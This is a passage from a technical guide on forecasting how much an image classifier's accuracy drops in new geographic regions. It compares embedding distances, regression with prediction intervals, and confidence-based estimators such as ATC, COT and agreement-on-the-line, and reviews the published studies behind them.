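| Optimal transport, squared-distance cost | 4 | 1 |
| MMD², with $\sigma^2 = 2$ | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Best domain classifier, AUC | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 10.3 points |

Four of the five distances put Region A farther from the source, although the classifier loses accuracy only in Region B. The average cosine distance is 1 for both regions, and even between the source and itself, because the source embeddings point equally in opposite directions and average to zero. These are exact values for unlimited samples, so more images would not change them.

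Measuring only along the direction the classifier uses gives the right order here, with a squared Fréchet distance of 0 for Region A and 1 for Region B. Meyer and Pebesma's importance weights have the same effect, because the first coordinate has no importance in this classifier. However, the analyst can then no longer detect changes that lie entirely in an unused direction, like the golf courses in the earlier crop example.

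A forecaster can't tell whether accuracy will fall even from the distance along the direction that the classifier uses. In a third region, the classes might move apart to (0, 2) and (0, −2), perhaps because the local buildings are more distinctive. The squared Fréchet distance is then 0.68, all of it along that direction, and accuracy rises to 97.7%.

### Which distance to use

The sample sizes below are rough guides based on the chance values above, and they assume roughly independent images.

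| Distance | Images from each region | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, self-distances subtracted | About 100 | Quick first look | Misses everything except a change in the average |
| Fréchet | About 500 for 16 components, 5,000 for 50 | Comparing regions when only source summaries are available | Makes regions with few images look far away |
| MMD | A few hundred | Comparing regions with unequal samples | Depends on the width $\sigma$ |
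| Optimal transport | Several hundred to a few thousand | Ranking regions and finding images with no good match | Slow-shrinking chance distance |
| Domain classifier | Several hundred, more for subtle shifts | Checking overlap before importance weighting | Cannot rank regions that it separates perfectly |
| Dissimilarity index | Any number from the target | Deciding which images or places to trust | Depends on the cross-validation method |

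For most teams with a few hundred images per region, MMD on about 30 principal components is a sensible default, computed once on all components and once on the part of the embedding that the classifier uses. The dissimilarity index is a useful addition for a team that plans to label some images, because it identifies specific images to label. Optimal transport is worth the extra computing when the regions contain several distinct landscapes, which comparing means and covariances can fail to distinguish.

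Predicting accuracy drops from distances requires a measure that still distinguishes far regions from very far ones, so a domain classifier is a poor choice if its AUC is near 1 for every region. Settings such as $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ must also stay the same across regions.

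## Turning a distance into a predicted drop in accuracy

An MMD of 0.06 might correspond to a 2-point or a 30-point drop in accuracy, depending on the encoder, the settings and the classifier. To convert distances into percentage points, the forecaster needs labelled reference regions, and holds out each one in turn to measure its distance and how much accuracy the classifier loses there.

### Fitting the line

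With $K$ labelled regions, the procedure is:

1. Hold out one region and train the classifier on the others. If the encoder is fixed, only the linear head needs retraining, which is cheap.
2. Measure the distance $d_i$ between the training regions and the region left out, with the same encoder, reduction, settings and number of images every time.
3. Measure the accuracy drop $y_i$ from the training regions to the region left out.
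4. Repeat for every region and fit the line $y = a + bd$ by least squares.
5. Measure the distance $d_0$ from all the training regions to the target region, and read the predicted drop off the line.

Labelled regions that played no part in training the classifier can serve as reference regions without any retraining.

The predicted drop needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true drop in 95% of new regions:

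$$a + b d_0 \;\pm\; t\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(d_0 - \bar d)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical gap between the observed drops and the line: the square root of the sum of squared gaps divided by $K-2$. The multiplier $t$ is 2.45 for eight regions and approaches 1.96 as $K$ grows. These figures for eight regions are invented:

| Reference region | Distance | Drop | Drop on the line |
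|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 0.2 | 12 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 0.4 | 15 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9 points | 14 points |
| 6 | 0.6 | 22 points | 16 points |
| 7 | 0.7 | 14 points | 18 points |
| 8 | 0.8 | 21 points | 20 points |

The fitted line is $y = 4 + 20d$, and $s$ is 4.4 points. For a target region at distance 0.5, the predicted drop is 14 points, plus or minus 11.4. A classifier with 80% accuracy at home would have a forecast accuracy of 66%, with a range of 55% to 77%. Plotting software often draws a much narrower band around a fitted line, ±3.9 points here. That band covers the uncertainty about the average drop at that distance, and a single new region can easily fall outside it.

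One way to check whether the distance helps is to refit the line without each region in turn and predict that region's drop. This gives a mean absolute error of 4.5 points. Ignoring distance and predicting the average drop of the other seven regions gives 5.7 points, so here the distance reduces the error by only about a point.

The drop is harder to predict when the target region is farther away than every reference region. At distance 1.2, the formula gives a drop of 28 points, give or take 17, and even this wider interval relies on the line staying straight beyond the data.

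### Origins of the method, and an objection

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, introduced this kind of regression for image classifiers. Few real datasets share the same classes, so they made their own reference sets from labelled pictures. They replaced the backgrounds with random patches of other photographs and applied three edits chosen at random from six, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The labels remained valid because the objects stayed the same. They made 3,000 altered sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday photographs. The rank correlation between a set's Fréchet distance from the training data and the classifier's accuracy on it was about −0.91.

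The line's predictions were worse on real datasets. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 9.9 percentage points on two real digit datasets and 8.6 on three photograph datasets. It predicted 79.8% accuracy on the Caltech photographs, but the true figure was 93.4%. Caltech's pictures have simple backgrounds, which makes them both unlike the training photographs and easy to classify.

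A small neural network that also used the means and covariances of the embeddings cut the errors to 1.5 and 3.0 points, but it needed hundreds of altered datasets to train on, while the linear fit was stable with 50. A team with a dozen labelled countries therefore has to use the linear fit. Deng and Zheng also warn that the method will still produce an estimate, but a wrong one, if the new dataset has entirely different classes.

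Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a line fitted on one kind of shift works on another. They fitted lines to artificial corruptions, such as blur, using a dozen networks trained on ImageNet. On other artificial corruptions, the Fréchet distance gave a mean absolute error of 3.9 points, as good as any method they tried. They then applied the lines to natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. There, assuming no loss of accuracy gave an error of 23 points, and distances from a domain classifier did hardly better. MMD had an error of about 10 points. Using the classifier's average confidence as the forecast, without a fitted line, gave 9.2 points and beat the Fréchet distance. The best predictor was the change in average confidence between the original and shifted datasets, with an error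 of 5.0 points.

Garg and colleagues generalize the objection. The relation between a distance and accuracy can differ from one kind of shift to the next, so choosing reference sets that resemble the coming shift requires knowing that shift in advance. They tested this on a set of 17 classes of living things from BREEDS, fitting a line on shifts with familiar subtypes of each class and then applying it to subtypes missing from training. The average error was 13.3 points, compared with 24.4 points without a line and 10.2 points for their own method, ATC, which needs no reference sets. The predictor in this test was the change in average confidence, so the result is evidence about fitting a line but only weak evidence about embedding distances in particular.

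For geography, the objection means that reference regions should differ from the source in the same ways as the target does. Suppose a team fits a line on ten European countries, where accuracy drops mostly because familiar crops appear in different proportions. The slope may be badly wrong for a country with crops and field shapes that Europe lacks.

### Tests across continents and biomes

Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021), in *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*, measured drops between continents without fitting a line. They used 252 satellite scenes from around the world and trained a network on one continent at a time to give every pixel one of eight land-cover classes. They kept back a fifth of each continent's scenes to measure accuracy at home. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

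| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Australia | Europe | N. America | S. America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | **64.3** | 46.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 58.9 |
| Asia | 47.2 | **69.4** | 50.1 | 57.6 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| Australia | 42.5 | 38.0 | **68.2** | 41.9 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Europe | 51.0 | 63.0 | 45.2 | **79.2** | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| N. America | 54.8 | 63.0 | 47.7 | 67.4 | **52.9** | 65.8 |
| S. America | 51.6 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 | **75.7** |

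Accuracy averaged 68.3% on the models' home continents and 51.9% on the others, a drop of 16.4 points. The 30 drops have a standard deviation of 12.4 points, and some are negative because the North American model did better on four other continents than on its own. For the European model, the paper's text gives lower figures than its table, 70.5% at home and 42.4% in Africa, but the drop is the same. The labels are only about 81% accurate and come in blocks 500 metres wide, so part of the variation is noise.

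Hu and colleagues ran the same test across seasons. In their table, accuracy averaged 53.8% in the training season and 54.0% in the others, which does not support their conclusion that accuracy tends to be lower out of season.

To explain the gaps between continents, they sorted the images into 16 clusters by average colour and infrared brightness, and compared each continent's mix of clusters by eye. Australia's mix looked unlike the others, and models trained elsewhere did worst there, averaging 45.4% accuracy. Africa and South America had similar mixes, but this predicted accuracy in only one direction. The African model's best result abroad was in South America, while the South American model did better in Europe and North America than in Africa.

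*Transfer Learning with Pretrained Remote Sensing Transformers*, by Fuller, Millard and Green, reports a more systematic test. They divided expert-labelled satellite images into 14 biomes, trained a model on each, and tested it on the other 13, which gave 182 transfers for each of nine kinds of model. For each transfer they computed the Fréchet similarity of the two biomes' embeddings, defined as 1 divided by the Fréchet distance. The rank correlation between this similarity and accuracy in the target biome averaged 0.41 over the nine kinds of model. Comparing the biomes' true class proportions, which requires labels, did only slightly better, at 0.42.

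The team correlated distance with accuracy in the target region, not with the drop in accuracy. The choice doesn't matter for a single classifier, whose home accuracy is constant, but it does across 14 classifiers with different home accuracies. Sample size may also account for some of the correlation, because a shortage of images can both increase a region's measured distance and make its model less accurate, even if its landscape is not unusual. Tundra had only 160 labelled tiles, which the team cut into 640 images, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the embeddings. Its covariance estimate was therefore singular, and the Fréchet distance between tundra and every other biome was probably too large. Models trained on tundra also had the lowest average accuracy in other biomes, 43.1%, probably in part because they had so little training data.

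Fuller and colleagues report that their best model's confidence explained 56% of the variance in its accuracy, while Fréchet similarity explained only 19%. The 56% is the square of 0.750, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between average confidence in a biome and accuracy there. They do not explain how they calculated the 19%. All their correlations for distances are rank correlations, and 0.19 is about the square of 0.44, so the 19% may be a share of the variance in ranks, not in accuracy. If so, the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that confidence was very probably the better predictor.

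Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues used FMoW-WILDS with five continents as regions. Larger cosine and optimal transport distances went with larger losses, but the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.27, so chance could easily explain the trend. If the test counted all 20 ordered pairs of continents, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.34. Greater distance in miles was weakly associated with smaller losses.

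### Adding location to the distance

The same group's 2026 study, in which Zhang and colleagues compared countries instead of continents, has the strongest results so far. Their method, GeoSpOT, is optimal transport with a cost that combines how different two images look and how different their locations are. For a source image with embedding $u_i$ and location $\ell_i$, and a target image with embedding $v_j$ and location $m_j$, the cost is

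$$c_{ij} = \lambda\, d_{\text{image}}(u_i, v_j)^p + (1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{place}}(\ell_i, m_j)^p$$

The cost depends only on the images when $\lambda = 1$ and only on the locations when $\lambda = 0$. If two images have a cosine distance of 0.30 and their locations have a distance of 0.10, then $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 1$ give a cost of 0.20.

The location term can be the distance over the Earth's surface, or it can come from a location encoder, a neural network that computes an embedding of a place from its latitude and longitude alone. During training, a second network computes embeddings of pictures taken at known coordinates. Training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own coordinates and away from those of other places, so two distant places that look alike in pictures can have similar location embeddings. Two such encoders are SatCLIP, trained on satellite images, and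 GeoCLIP, trained on photographs from Flickr.

Once trained, a location encoder works without any images from the target region, but it cannot account for anything particular to the user's images, such as a dry month or a new sensor.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on each country, tested it on the others, and compared the losses with the distances. The table gives the size of the rank correlation, with R² in brackets. R² is the share of the variance in the losses that a straight line accounts for.

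| Distance uses | Geo-YFCC (photographs) | FMoW-WILDS (satellite) | GeoDE (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.71 (0.51) | 0.46 (0.14) | 0.34 (0.19) |
| GeoCLIP | 0.70 (0.49) | 0.65 (0.41) | 0.33 (0.08) |
| Images and GeoCLIP | 0.74 (0.56) | 0.62 (0.29) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| SatCLIP | 0.55 (0.30) | 0.49 (0.25) | 0.24 (0.07) |
| Images and SatCLIP | 0.67 (0.45) | 0.56 (0.28) | 0.28 (0.10) |
| Distance over the Earth | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.24 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.02) |
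| Images and distance over the Earth | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.36 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.05) |

GeoCLIP predicted the drop in accuracy about as well as the images did on two datasets and clearly better on satellite images, even though it was trained on Flickr photographs. A likely reason is that photographs carry information about wealth, building style and climate, which also affect how land use looks from above. On FMoW-WILDS, adding the images to GeoCLIP made the prediction slightly worse.

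Plain geographic distance was the weakest predictor on all three datasets. Zhou, Okin and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological dissimilarity matters more than geographical distance when predicting land surface indicators*, reached a similar conclusion using field data from the western United States. Their models' errors rose with distance between ecological regions, but the team could also predict the errors from how much the regions differed ecologically.

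The mixed rows use $\lambda = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues also tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the best value differed between datasets, apparently because image and location distances have different scales. If image distances run from 0.1 to 0.2 and location distances from 0 to 1, an equally weighted sum mostly reflects location. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\lambda$. A forecaster can choose it using the reference regions, but has to test the result on regions not used to choose it, or the correlation will look better than it is.

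GeoSpOT measures losses relative to a model trained in the target country, which is the Δ defined at the start. A predicted Δ of −20% does not give an accuracy, because the local model's accuracy is unknown. The imported model would reach 72% if a local model would reach 90%, but only 48% if a local model would reach 60%. To forecast the accuracy drop as defined here, a team has to refit the line using drops relative to the model's accuracy in its home region, and the published correlations may not hold for those drops.

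### Choosing training regions and drawing maps

Distances can also help decide where the training images should come from. Zhang and colleagues build the training set one country at a time, each time adding the one that brings the pooled images closest to the target. For Brazil, the method picked neighbours such as Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal. A country that resembles one already chosen adds little, so the chosen countries were not simply the ones closest to Brazil.

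They tested this on Geo-YFCC with China, Brazil and the United States as targets and 2,000 training images drawn from one, two or five countries. Choosing countries by any of the distances gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. For China and the United States, the best distance-based choice of either two or five countries also beat a harder baseline, 2,000 images spread over all the other countries. Using more countries raised accuracy for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States, and the right number can't be known beforehand without target labels.

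The group also draws what it calls applicability maps, which colour each country by its distance from a chosen one. Canada and Australia, for example, appear close to the United States. The maps are useful for shortlisting countries, but they don't show predicted accuracy, and each has its own colour scale. Unlike Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability, they have no threshold beyond which a user should stop trusting the classifier.

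### Pairs that share a region

The published correlations rest on fewer independent observations than data points, because each region appears in many pairs. The 25 countries in the FMoW-WILDS test make 600 ordered pairs, and the 14 biomes make 182. In the biome study, models from elsewhere averaged 75.9% in tropical moist forests and 48.8% in montane grasslands. If montane grasslands are hard to classify, all 13 transfers into them score low for the same reason. An ordinary significance test would count them as 13 separate pieces of evidence and give a p-value that is too small. The same problem further weakens the five-continent result, which was already not significant.

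A regression can allow for this by giving every region its own terms:

$$y_{st} = a + b\,d_{st} + u_s + v_t + e_{st}$$

Here $u_s$ is how much more accuracy than average a classifier from source $s$ loses in every target, $v_t$ is how much more than average every classifier loses in target $t$, and $e_{st}$ is what remains. This is a mixed-effects model. *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also used a mixed-effects regression, but for models of commuting flows rather than images, trained on one American state and tested on counties in the others.

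A simpler check is to shuffle the region names in the table of distances, keep the accuracy drops fixed, and recompute the correlation a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Five continents have only 120 orderings, so even a perfect correlation could not give a p-value below about 0.008.

To test how well a line would have predicted the drop in Kenya, the forecaster has to fit it without any pair that includes Kenya. None of the four geographic studies reports its forecast error for regions left out in this way. Their correlations measure how well a line matches the data it was fitted to.

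### Unequal drops in the two directions

The Fréchet distance, MMD and optimal transport are symmetric, so they give the same distance from Europe to North America as from North America to Europe, and predict the same drop in both directions. In Hu and colleagues' table, however, the European model lost 18.0 points in North America, while the North American model gained 14.5 points in Europe. The 30 drops in the table imply that a symmetric distance could explain at most 52% of their variance. Some of the asymmetry is noise, since the North American model's home accuracy was measured on about 11 scenes.

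The same problem appears in the five-continent study, where models trained on Oceania lost the most performance on other continents, while transfers into Oceania were comparatively easy. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues attributed this mainly to sample size, since Oceania supplied 4,040 training images and the Americas 55,361. But size cannot be the whole explanation. After further training on ten labelled images per class from Oceania, the model from the Americas was 6% better than one trained on all of Oceania's images, but the model from Africa was 39% worse, even though Africa also had far more images than Oceania. The team noted that the Americas had plenty of examples of the classes common in Oceania.

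Zhou, Gao and colleagues compute Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring areas have similar characteristics, for the source and the target, and include the target's value minus the source's as a predictor. Swapping the regions reverses the sign of this difference, so a regression can predict a different loss in each direction. They found that the difference and an ordinary distance between feature distributions each helped to explain the losses. For image embeddings, the share of target images outside the source's area of applicability is a natural directional measure, because a varied source may cover a uniform target completely while the target covers little of the source.

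Asymmetry is less of a problem when forecasting for one classifier, because every transfer has the same source. The training set's size and the home accuracy are constant, so the line's intercept absorbs them. In Hu and colleagues' table, differences between sources account for about three quarters of the variance in drops, mostly because of the odd result for North America. A line fitted to several sources at once mixes this variation with the effect of distance. It is better to fit the line only to transfers out of the classifier's own source region, even if that leaves fewer points.

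### Large shifts that do no harm

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, give a clear example of a large distance without a drop in performance. Their model sorts microscope images of tissue into tumour and normal. Their reference was three hospitals that used the same scanner, and they tested the model on two hospitals with other scanners, in 20 batches of 5,000 images each. At both new hospitals, MMD and optimal transport distances were about 25 times as large as those between random samples from the reference, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first and rose slightly at the second. A third distance, the Mahalanobis distance, was about twice as large at the second hospital as at the first. The model's confidence fell at the first hospital and rose at the second, as its AUC did. Because the batches came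 from only two new hospitals, the results show that harmless shifts exist but not how common they are.

Similar distances can also go with very different accuracies. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested one network on many corrupted copies of the same small photographs. Two copies had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training data, but the network's accuracy was 61.1% on one and 47.0% on the other. Another two had MMD distances of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies of 66.5% and 47.7%. The researchers chose these pairs to show the problem, and accuracy may well fall with distance across their data as a whole. Even so, a line fitted to that trend would be off by at least about 7 points for one copy in the Fréchet pair and about 9 points for one in the MMD pair.

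Their alternative is to measure how well the classes separate in the target region. The forecaster groups the unlabelled images by predicted class, finds the centre $\mu_j$ of each group and the centre $\mu$ of all the images, and computes

$$S = \log\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\lVert \mu - \mu_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $m_j$ the number of images in group $j$. A high score means that the groups lie far apart, which usually goes with higher accuracy. The score can rise as well as fall when the classifier moves, so it can in principle separate a harmless shift from a harmful one, and it can replace the distance in the regression. Because it uses the number of images in each group, it grows with sample size, so every region needs the same number.

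On one set of artificially corrupted photographs, a linear fit of accuracy against this score had an R² of 0.970, compared with 0.847 for the best earlier method that required no extra training. The classes in that set were equal in size, but Xie and colleagues report that the score also works well when they are unequal. Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance did very well on artificial corruptions and poorly on natural shifts, so there is little reason to expect an R² close to 0.97 between countries.

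### From R² to percentage points

R² compares the variance left around the line with the variance of the drops:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance around the line}}{\text{variance of the drops}}$$

If the drops have a standard deviation of 12 points, close to the 12.4 in Hu and colleagues' table, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{1-R^2}$. About 95% of regions fall within 1.96 times that:

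| R² | Range around the predicted drop | Similar result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±24 points | No useful distance |
| 0.19 | ±21 points | Fréchet similarity between biomes |
| 0.41 | ±18 points | GeoCLIP distance, satellite images |
| 0.56 | ±16 points | Best GeoSpOT distance, photographs; confidence between biomes |
| 0.90 | ±7 points | None of the geographic studies |

The results in the last column are for different outcomes, such as target accuracy or loss relative to a local model, so the table only indicates how much precision each R² would give. If a classifier is 80% accurate at home and its predicted drop is 15 points, an R² of 0.56 would put its accuracy in the new region between 49% and 81%. An R² of 0.19 would widen that range to 44% to 86%. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take an R² of about 0.95.

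The choice of reference regions can also produce a high R². Suppose the scatter around the line is always 8 points. If the drops have a standard deviation of 12 points, R² is 0.56. Adding some extreme regions that raise the standard deviation to 20 points lifts R² to 0.84, but the forecast for an ordinary region is no more precise. The scatter in points, $s$, is therefore more useful to report.

These ranges also assume that the forecaster knows the line exactly. With few reference regions, uncertainty about the line widens the interval. For a scatter of 8 points and a target at an average distance, the interval is ±28 points with 5 reference regions, ±19 with 10, ±17 with 20 and ±16 with 50. Going from 5 regions to 10 therefore helps a great deal, but going beyond 20 helps very little, and narrowing the range much further requires a better predictor.

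## Estimating accuracy from the classifier's own predictions

The classifier returns a probability for every class on every image, labelled or not. Across biomes, its average confidence predicted accuracy better than the Fréchet similarity of the embeddings did. Methods that use these probabilities forecast accuracy directly as a percentage, so they need no reference regions, but they need labelled held-out images from the source region. No method can work for every kind of shift, so each relies on an assumption about how confidence behaves in the new region.

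### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest forecast is the average confidence over the $m$ target images:

$$\text{accuracy}_T \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_k\, p_k(x_j)$$

If four images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the forecast accuracy is their average, 75%. This is correct only if the classifier is well calibrated in the target region. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, particularly on unfamiliar images, so the forecast is usually too high.

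Temperature scaling is the standard remedy. The developer divides every class score by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and chooses the $T$ that best fits the labelled source images. The scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.66 at $T = 1$ and 0.50 at $T = 2$. The predicted class stays the same, so scaling does not affect accuracy. Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the error of the average-confidence forecast on FMoW-WILDS from 33.5 points to 12.8.

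Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the accuracy on source images and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\text{accuracy}_T \approx \text{accuracy}_S - (\text{confidence}_S - \text{confidence}_T)$$

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 86% average confidence in its home region, and its average confidence in the new region is 74%. Confidence has fallen by 12 points, so the forecast accuracy is 80 − 12 = 68%. DoC allows for an overconfident classifier but assumes that it is equally overconfident in both regions, here by 6 points. With the same scaled FMoW-WILDS classifiers, DoC's error was 4.5 points, which means that much of the 12.8-point error must already have been present on the source images. Garg and colleagues print the formula with the wrong sign, which would make a fall in confidence lower the predicted error. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal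 Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives the correct version.

DoC fails when accuracy falls and confidence does not, as happened to the crop-mapping model at sites with a different growing season.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, counts images instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Compute a confidence score for every labelled source image held out from training.
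2. Choose the threshold $t$ so that the share of source scores below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images.
3. Compute the same score for every target image. The share below $t$ is the predicted error rate.

If source accuracy is 80%, then 20% of the source scores fall below the threshold. If 35% of the target scores fall below the same threshold, the predicted target accuracy is 65%.

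The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. Probabilities of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 give a negative entropy of −0.69, while 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 give −0.85. The confidence is 0.66 in both cases, but the negative entropy is higher in the first, where nearly all the remaining probability is on one class.

ATC does not identify which images the classifier gets wrong. Some mistakes score above the threshold and some correct answers score below it. The forecast's error is exactly the difference between these two groups:

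$$\text{predicted} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{score} \ge t,\ \text{wrong}) - P(\text{score} < t,\ \text{right})$$

On source images the difference is zero, because step 2 makes it so. ATC assumes that it stays near zero in the target region, which is a different requirement from calibration. These invented figures, per 100 images, show what happens when the assumption holds and when it fails:

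| | Above $t$, right | Above $t$, wrong | Below $t$, right | Below $t$, wrong | ATC forecast | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 80% |
| Target, balance holds | 55 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 65% |
| Target, more confident mistakes | 45 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 55% |

The scores are identical in the last two rows, so the forecaster cannot tell them apart.

Garg and colleagues prove that the balance can hold when the background changes in a simple two-class model. A linear classifier adds up a reliable signal, such as an animal's shape, and an unreliable one, such as the scenery. An image's margin is how far its total lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong. Confidence depends only on the margin's size, not its sign. Suppose images with the usual scenery have margins from 3 to 9, so the classifier gets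 them all right. Images with misleading scenery have margins spread evenly from −2 to 4, so it gets a third of them wrong.

A threshold at a margin size of 1 works for any mixture of the two. A third of the images with misleading scenery fall below it, with margins between −1 and 1, and none of the others do. If misleading scenery rises from 10% of images at home to 60% in the new region, accuracy falls from 96.7% to 80%, and ATC forecasts both figures exactly.

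The result depends on the spread of the margins staying the same. Suppose the animals are also harder to see in the new region, so that the margins of images with misleading scenery run only from −2 to 0.5. The classifier now gets 80% of those images wrong, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. ATC forecasts an accuracy of 64%, but the true accuracy is 52%.

### Confidence optimal transport

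Average confidence can also be described as a transport problem. Putting all of an image's probability on a single label $k$ means moving $1 - p_k$ of it. For each image, the average-confidence method picks the label that requires moving the least, and the average amount moved is the predicted error. Lu and colleagues point out that this is the most optimistic choice of labels, because it accepts every prediction without correction.

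Confidence optimal transport (COT) assigns labels to the target images in the same class proportions as the source data. An image's mismatch is one minus the probability the classifier gives its assigned label, and the predicted error is the lowest average mismatch possible with those proportions. Suppose half the source animals are zebras and half are impalas, and the classifier gives four target images zebra probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It predicts "zebra" every time, with an average confidence of 75%. COT has to label two images as impalas, and choosing the last two gives the lowest average mismatch. The mismatches are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.4, so the forecast accuracy is 60%.

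COT therefore assumes that class proportions do not change, instead of requiring the classifier to be calibrated. If this assumption holds, COT's predicted error is at least half the gap between the predicted and true class proportions, however overconfident the classifier is. But species and land uses rarely keep the same proportions from one region to another. If the four animals are all zebras, for example, the classifier's accuracy is 100% and COT's forecast is 40 points too low. The calculation would work equally well with other proportions, so a forecaster with a local crop census could use the proportions from the census instead.

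The thresholded version, COTT, applies ATC's method to transport costs instead of confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of source images with a higher cost equals the source error rate, then counts target images above that threshold as errors. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four animals count as errors, so the forecast accuracy is 50%.

When Lu and colleagues tested COTT on the new subtypes in BREEDS, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.9 points on one dataset of everyday things and 10.5 on another, compared with 8.6 and 16.6 for ATC. In some of these tests, ATC predicted an error rate of about 10% when the true rate was close to 100%. On four other datasets with natural shifts, where the class proportions did change, neither method was consistently better. Lu and colleagues did not test either method on FMoW-WILDS.

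### Agreement between models

Another method uses two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. It forecasts accuracy as the share of target images on which the two networks give the same answer. If they agree on 700 images out of 1,000, the forecast is 70%. The method assumes that an ensemble of such networks is well calibrated in the target region. Networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts, and then they also agree on wrong answers.

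Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. They compared many networks on source and target images. On some datasets, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy forms a nearly straight line. On those datasets, agreement between pairs of networks forms nearly the same line, and anyone can measure agreement without labels. The method takes five steps:

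1. Collect at least three networks, and measure the source accuracy of each one.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair, once on source images and once on target images.
3. Apply the probit transform to all the percentages. This is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.
4. Fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
5. Put the classifier's source accuracy into the same line and transform the result back to a percentage.

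On FMoW-WILDS, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 60% source accuracy has a probit value of 0.253, so the line gives a target probit value of 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, which corresponds to 54.8% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%. A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.3 percentage points.

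The forecaster can check this method without labels, because if the agreement points do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On FMoW-WILDS, the agreement line had an R² of 0.995. On iWildCam, the camera-trap collection, R² was only 0.42, and the slopes of the two lines were 0.41 and 0.70. For a network with 70% source accuracy, the agreement line would forecast 54.8%, while the accuracy line gives 62.9%. The refined version's average error on iWildCam was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for ATC and 4.5 for plain average confidence. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, was the other exception among the eight datasets in the main comparison.

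Users do not need to train dozens of networks. Baek and colleagues also used checkpoints saved during a single training run, with an average error of 2.2 points on one set of everyday photographs and 3.6 on another. The two lines coincide only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests or nearest neighbours.

### A second opinion from a vision-language model

All the methods so far depend on networks trained on the source data, which may share the same blind spots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in an outside model. Their method, FRAP, uses a vision-language model such as CLIP or the similar SigLIP. These models can score an image against a written description of each class without any training on the task. FRAP has four steps:

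1. Run the classifier and the vision-language model on every target image. The vision-language model's raw scores are so close together that its probabilities are almost equal for all classes.
2. Choose a temperature for the vision-language model that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's over the whole target set. This needs no labels.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
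4. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and add up the products. As in ATC, a threshold set on source images decides which scores count as mistakes.

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "school", 0.2 for "hospital" and 0.1 for "factory". If CLIP gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If CLIP instead gives "hospital" 0.7 and "school" 0.2, the averages are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.415. With a threshold of 0.45, the image now counts as a mistake, although the classifier's own confidence is unchanged.

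FRAP assumes that the shift is covariate shift and that the classifier's confidence is a reasonable scale for adjusting the outside model. An overconfident classifier will therefore make the outside model overconfident too.

### Errors in percentage points on satellite images

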